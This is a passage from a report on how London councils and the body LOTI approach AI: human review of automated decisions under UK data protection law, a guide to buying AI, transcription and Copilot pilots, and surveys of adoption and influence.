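Councils had begun to address this worry by naming an officer as the "human in the loop", who checks an AI system's output and can correct it. In LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* (March 2025), Nutt questioned whether such checks work. The officer might lack the time or skills, or be unable to see how the system reached its answer, and might be unfairly blamed when something went wrong. Nutt feared what the researcher Ben Green called "a false sense of security", in which councils adopt riskier systems because they believe a person will catch the errors. He still saw reasons to keep people involved, since they can be held to account and residents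 may prefer them.

The law firm Shoosmiths examined the legal side in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London Councils. The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, has special rules for solely automated decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Deciding who gets housing or benefits has a legal effect. An officer clicking "approve" does not take a decision outside the rules, because the person's involvement has to be meaningful. Shoosmiths cited European guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also cited an Austrian case in which the court gave weight to training staff to assess cases independently, checking results routinely, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people affected.

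The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, is more specific. Under this guidance, the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have real discretion in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. An officer who must approve 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which would be hard to defend as meaningful review in a complicated case.

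LOTI gave Shoosmiths four situations in which councils might rely on a person.

| Situation | Legal position, according to Shoosmiths |
|---|---|
| An officer gives feedback to a model during training | The special rules do not directly apply, but general data protection principles do if the work uses personal data |
| A board or purchasing team chooses which AI tools to use | The same, with added duties to keep data secure and supervise suppliers |
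| An officer reviews and corrects a model's output while running a service | The special rules may apply if the output concerns decisions about individuals, so the council must check whether those decisions are solely automated |
| A resident tells the council that an output or decision is wrong | The council must work out whether this is a request for review or an objection, because its duties differ |

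Councils could easily be too reassured by the first two, because even a board's careful examination of a tool before purchase does not review the case of a resident who applies a year later.

### What the law now permits

Until this year, an organisation could take a significant decision by automated means alone only if the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it or the person consented. Councils therefore had a strong reason to keep an officer in each decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes that general restriction but keeps a narrower one for decisions that use special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions. These decisions still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

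Shoosmiths described the law as it stood on 1 January 2026, before this change took effect on 5 February. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026 preserve the earlier safeguards for decisions taken before that date.

A council can now rely on its public tasks as the legal basis for many solely automated decisions. It must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Decisions based even "partly" on special category data, such as health data, remain restricted. For council tax, software could assess whether someone lives alone and qualifies for a discount, but a reduction for a disabled resident would normally involve health data, so the restriction would apply. For the same reason, councils will hardly be able to use the new freedom in adult social care.

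Other duties may matter as much as the restriction that has gone. A council must give meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and Shoosmiths thought this might put many off automating decisions, since even developers cannot fully explain some AI systems. Public bodies cannot hand their equality duty to a supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police could not meet that duty when the maker of its facial recognition software would not release the details needed to test it for bias. The government's AI playbook, last updated before the Act, still lists fully automated decision-making among the uses to avoid.

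Councils do not yet have final guidance on the new rules. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator had also asked for evidence on agentic AI by 20 November to inform a later statutory code. The uncertainty affects practice, and ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

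### Why LOTI asks for more

LOTI does not want councils to use all of this freedom. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, which introduces the Shoosmiths report, says there must always be a person who can control an automated process, explain why specific things happened and respond directly to residents. LOTI replaced the phrase "humans in the loop" with "humans in the lead" to express this.

Suppose software wrongly refuses a resident the council tax discount for living alone because her adult son still gets post at the address. Data protection law would allow the council to run the system without an officer checking the case first, as long as the resident could get a person to intervene afterwards. Under LOTI's principle, someone must be in control of the system from the start and able to explain why it refused this particular resident, not just how it weighs evidence in general.

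However, LOTI's principle does not clearly require an officer to approve each refusal. A manager who can stop the system, trace the refusal to the son's post and correct it might satisfy LOTI, although the original decision would still count as solely automated under the ICO's draft. In that respect, the principle is less strict than LOTI's 2023 rule that staff should make decisions themselves. It is strictest about systems that nobody at the council can explain, which it would keep out of services even where a council had found a lawful way to use them.

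## How other public bodies took up LOTI's work

Councils don't have to follow LOTI's advice, so its influence depends on what others do with it. Some organisations have listed its guidance as a useful resource, while others have adapted its material or worked with LOTI on something new. Researchers and journalists have also commented on its work. Adaptation is the best evidence of influence because it changes a document that somebody else relies on. A listing is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many people open the link.

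Knowledge Hub, an online library for public sector staff, had an entry for LOTI's staff guide by 2 October 2023, less than a month after LOTI presented its findings. Kate Cooper created the entry, LOTI's *Generative AI* (2023), and thought the guide relevant to all types of council. The guidance also reached a European audience through Major Cities of Europe's *2025 Issy-Les-Moulineaux* (2025), a page of resources on AI governance in local public bodies.

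### Looking for LOTI in council policies

Some uses of LOTI's work can be hard to trace. Its licence requires anyone who adapts the documents to credit LOTI, but a council can borrow an idea without the wording, and many staff policies are available only on an intranet.

The GLA, which helps to fund LOTI, answered a freedom of information request about AI in October 2023. According to the GLA's *FOI* (2023), it had no AI policy, only internal guidance, and had "contributed to" LOTI's guidance, which is joint work rather than adoption. The GLA also answered "no" when asked whether it used AI for press releases, reports or policy documents. This answer probably covers only official use, since LOTI had just found that most council use came from individual officers acting on their own initiative. The GLA's *FOI* (2025) confirms that it had an AI policy by February 2025.

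The City of London Corporation (2025) announced its own rules for generative AI in October 2025. Staff must label AI content, check it for accuracy and take full responsibility for using it. These requirements resemble LOTI's six rules, but the announcement does not mention LOTI, and any careful organisation might have arrived at the same rules. The Corporation is also stricter than LOTI in requiring staff to declare every intended use to an internal board. LOTI asked officers to disclose AI only when it played a significant part in something important.

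Camden Council tests generative AI in six-month cycles with 100 to 200 staff, who are exploring 75 possible uses. The council's paper *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme* traces its principles to a Data Charter that the council wrote with panels of residents in 2021 and 2023, and does not mention LOTI. Staff must pass an assessment before they get full access to the approved tools, and each new tool or use goes through a data protection impact assessment and a separate AI risk assessment.

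The cabinet of Broxtowe, a district in Nottinghamshire, heard that its policy drew on "the LGA template", according to the borough council's *Use of Generative AI*. Socitm, a membership body for people who run public sector IT, offers another template. Councils may find these templates more convenient than LOTI's staff guide, because a template already has the form of a policy, while the guide is advice to an individual officer.

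LOTI may still have influenced some of these councils through its meetings and networks. The three councils do not credit LOTI in these public accounts of their rules, and similar wording is not enough to show whether LOTI influenced them.

### A guide to buying AI

LOTI's influence outside London is easier to see in its joint work. The main example is *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide for English councils that the LGA wrote with LOTI, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission and published in April 2025. Victoria Blyth of LOTI, one of the lead authors, explained in LOTI's *New guide to procurement, implementation and ongoing use of AI-based technologies* that information governance officers in London boroughs had originally drawn up many of the questions for their own councils.

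The guide helps councils comply with data protection law and the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires them to consider how their decisions affect discrimination, equality of opportunity and relations between groups.

Before buying, a council should define its problem and ask whether something other than AI would solve it. It should look for evidence that the product has worked in similar circumstances, decide how to measure success, and assess the risks to privacy and equality. If the council finds a high privacy risk that it cannot reduce enough, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The effort should match the stakes, so software that identifies vulnerable residents needs more scrutiny than software that manages traffic.

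When choosing a supplier, the council should ask what data the AI learned from, how the company tested it for bias and what will happen if it fails. Suppliers may ask for a confidentiality agreement, but the council should warn them that freedom of information law still applies. The contract should state who may use the council's data, whether the supplier may train AI on it, and when the council can end the arrangement.

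After the purchase, the council should check whether the expected benefits have arrived and look for any sign of discrimination. It should review its assessments at least at each annual contract review, and again if the supplier adds AI to a product the council already uses. Otherwise, staff at a council that bought an ordinary records system in 2022 could end up relying on AI that nobody had assessed.

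The LGA illustrates the process with a council that has cut its call centre and wants a chatbot. The council's equality assessments show that it must keep some call staff for older and disabled residents, and that the chatbot may not work well for people whose first language is not English. The council interviews four suppliers. Two cannot answer questions about the equality duty or the diversity of their training data, and a third cannot guarantee that data will stay in the UK. The council hires the fourth, has translation built in to the chatbot, and receives satisfaction figures for each language every month.

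Separate figures matter because an average can hide a serious failure. In another of the LGA's examples, 95% of users are satisfied with a tool, but most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 in multi-generational households. If the tool had 2,000 users, 100 would be dissatisfied. If 60 of them belonged to a group of only 80 users, the tool would be failing three-quarters of that group.

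But finding this out requires collecting data on ethnic origin, which has extra legal protection. The guide also tells councils to minimise the personal data they use, and figures for very small groups can identify people. Each council has to decide for itself how to balance these concerns against the need for the data.

The LGA calls deciding not to buy a "legitimate outcome". This is useful support for an officer who has doubts about a product that senior managers already want.

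The guide asks councils to decide whether a supplier may train AI on their data. In the accompanying *Procurement checklists for building equality and data protection into your AI commissioning* (2026), LOTI adds that allowing this is "not recommended".

### Why councils still find the guidance confusing

The buying guide addressed part of a complaint by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. *Local authorities need clear and consistent guidance on AI procurement* reports that the institute's researchers analysed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation from 2010 to 2024 and found that councils had no clear, comprehensive or consistent account of how to buy AI in the public interest. In particular, the documents did not make clear how councils should apply fairness, define public benefit or make AI understandable to the people it affects.

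The LGA cited the institute's work as one reason for its guide. The guide, backed by both regulators, gives councils the main questions about privacy and equality in one place. But the LGA expressly excluded ethics from its scope, and the guide does not define public benefit.

A year later, the 60 councils that spoke to MHCLG Digital still found the guidance fragmented. They also said that it usually reduced ethics to data protection and statutory duties, with too little on how AI affects people's behaviour and jobs. The buying guide concentrates on those duties, so a council could work through every question in it without discussing how a tool will affect its staff. These councils chose to attend the ministry's sessions, so they may have had more trouble with the guidance than most.

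The ministry is now paying the LGA to help produce an AI playbook for councils and a standard template that combines the assessments. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reports that the ICO also plans a resource to help public bodies and smaller firms check off-the-shelf AI services before buying them. The standard template looks the most promising of these because it could replace paperwork, while the playbook and the ICO's resource will mostly give councils more to read.

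### Testing Minute in 22 councils

LOTI also worked with the LGA on the 2025 pilot of Minute, the transcription tool built by the government's Incubator for AI (i.AI). More than 150 council officers attended a demonstration that February. Fifty-two councils applied, and i.AI chose 25 for a six-week trial. Of these, 22 took part, with over 400 users. The other three dropped out for reasons including a lack of staff time, technical obstacles and fatigue from trying too many AI tools.

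LOTI mainly helped solve a legal problem. An organisation that handles personal data on another's behalf needs a data processing agreement, which is normally part of the purchase contract, but i.AI was providing Minute free and without a contract. The LGA therefore used LOTI's expertise to produce a standard agreement that every council could use, and the government department responsible for Minute reviewed it. LOTI also set up the online hub where councils shared documents, and 78% of them rated the hub very or extremely useful.

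As part of this pilot, the LGA, LOTI and councils including Wokingham adapted the principles of the buying guide into a readiness toolkit for transcription tools, with advice on matters such as consent and staff training. Councils helped refine the toolkit during the trial. Other councils also reused Wokingham's completed risk assessments instead of starting from scratch.

Even with this help, internal approval was slow. Three of the 22 councils finished in under two weeks, ten took two to four weeks, and nine needed more than a month, for a trial meant to last six weeks. Councils raised similar concerns in different ways, and some required explicit consent for transcription while others relied on a different legal basis. Some of the caution was reasonable, because Minute was an early version that had not gone through standard security tests. In 81% of councils, staff leading the pilot found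 the shared approach very or extremely helpful with approval and related problems, but there is no record of how long approval would have taken without it.

Minute cost 50p a meeting to run, and less than £3 per user per month. If an officer's time costs £30 an hour, saving six minutes a month covers the running cost. That calculation excludes the work of approving the tool, checking its notes and training people, and one council found that some staff did not know what a browser was.

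### How much time the tools saved

Some users said that Minute had halved the time they spent taking notes. One council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the type of meeting. When asked whether they would recommend Minute, councils gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10.

A pilot like this can show that a tool works well enough in real meetings for people to want to keep it, and it can reveal technical faults and hidden costs. It cannot reliably measure the time saved without figures for similar meetings written up the usual way. For example, an officer who used to spend an hour on notes might report spending half an hour now but forget to count another 20 minutes correcting the AI's draft, so the real saving would be ten minutes. The councils had also volunteered and picked their own users, who may have been keener than average.

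Ealing's four-month trial of Copilot in 2024 has the same weakness. It involved 250 staff, and the council used surveys, group sessions and interviews with about 25 of them. LOTI's *Learnings and Reflections from GenAI Trial at Ealing Council*, by Ada Maymó Costa of the council, reports that 86% of staff in the survey said they saved at least 30 minutes a day, and up to a quarter said more than 90. Staff wanted more reliable and consistent results.

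If the 86% applied to all 250 people, 215 of them would together be saving at least 107 hours a day, the equivalent of about 15 full-time posts. A gain that large should lead to shorter queues or more finished work, but Costa's account gives no measure of either and mentions no comparison group.

Larger trials in central government give some reason for caution. The Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot with 1,000 staff. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that it saved most of them time, especially on written work, but that some other tasks took longer and the department found no evidence that productivity had improved. Staff may well have used the time they saved for something the evaluation did not measure. The Department for Work and Pensions ran a trial with 3,549 staff and surveyed a comparison group as well as Copilot users (DWP, 2026). Councils would need a similar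 comparison to find out how much of a reported saving is due to the tool.

The next version of Minute should produce better evidence. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes plans to measure how long housing officers spend on case notes, and how backlogs build up, before five partner councils try the tool. LOTI's Sarbjit Bakhshi has called for this kind of baseline, although the ministry does not credit LOTI with the idea. The ministry hopes to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year.

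### How far councils have adopted AI

The LGA's newest survey of AI in English councils, reported in *State of the Sector* (2025), ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of the respondents, 95% were using or exploring AI, up from 85% in early 2024. But 52% placed themselves at the beginning of their work with AI, and only 7% considered their council a leader. Among those using or exploring AI, 83% had adopted generative AI.

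The results cover 104 of 317 councils, a response rate of 33%, including 11 of the 33 in London. The LGA warned against treating them as representative. About 31 of the 104 responses date from early 2024, because the LGA combined 30 new responses with those of the 74 councils that had answered then, and only 58% of those 74 sent an update.

Councils had made more progress on AI policies than on savings. The LGA found that 41% used a specific AI policy to manage risk, up 13 percentage points from the first survey, but only 21% had realised cost savings. Two-thirds of those buying or already paying for AI tools had at least moderate difficulty identifying where AI could add value. The buying guide came out two months after the survey closed, so the survey could not measure whether it helped.

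A larger study by Heriot-Watt University and GoLLM covered 208 councils across the UK. Eichler (2026) reported in *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* that some were advancing quickly while many were still in the earliest stages. *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025*, which relied on senior managers' answers, found that several small councils did much better than expected and some well-resourced ones did worse.

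*AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a University of Birmingham study, examined the results of using AI rather than readiness to use it. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies and spoke to 35 people from 22 organisations, and found little robust evidence of AI's effects. The best-supported gains were in tasks such as transcription, where an officer can easily check the output. Time savings became cash savings only when a council could cut an outside cost, such as a translation contract. Fenning found no evidence of an effect on the number of council jobs. Councils are more likely to publicise successes than failures, so the case studies probably overstate the benefits of AI, which makes the lack of robust evidence more significant.

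Fenning also described LOTI's generative AI guidance as relevant to councils outside London. He consulted LOTI, among other organisations, so his view is informed but is not an independent test of the guidance.

### Whether boroughs follow LOTI's advice

Worthy and colleagues, from Birkbeck, a college of the University of London, and the civic technology charity mySociety, mapped AI in the London boroughs by searching official documents, news stories and logs of information requests. Their study is the closest thing to a check on LOTI's influence. They found AI most often in adult social care, with 12 uses, followed by housing with seven. In Hillingdon, an AI chatbot handles 40% of all contact with residents.

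LOTI had recommended that councils set up a board of experts to oversee AI. Worthy and colleagues found such boards in only four boroughs, with three more in progress. Eleven had published a strategy or similar document, and four had entries in the national register of algorithmic tools. This troubled the researchers because London, with its long experience of algorithms and relatively strong local scrutiny, should be an easy test.

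The count may be too low, because a board that meets in private and publishes nothing would be easy to miss. The four boroughs also did not necessarily act on LOTI's advice. Barnsley and Buckinghamshire, which are outside London, have AI boards too, and Buckinghamshire set up its board before introducing Copilot.

No published study appears to have tested whether LOTI's guidance changed how council staff use AI. The GLA's 2024 evaluation found that LOTI's members valued its work, but this does not show whether the guidance changed what staff did. Researchers could test this by giving the staff guide to some teams before others and comparing how often each team pasted residents' details into an unapproved tool or missed an error planted in an AI draft.
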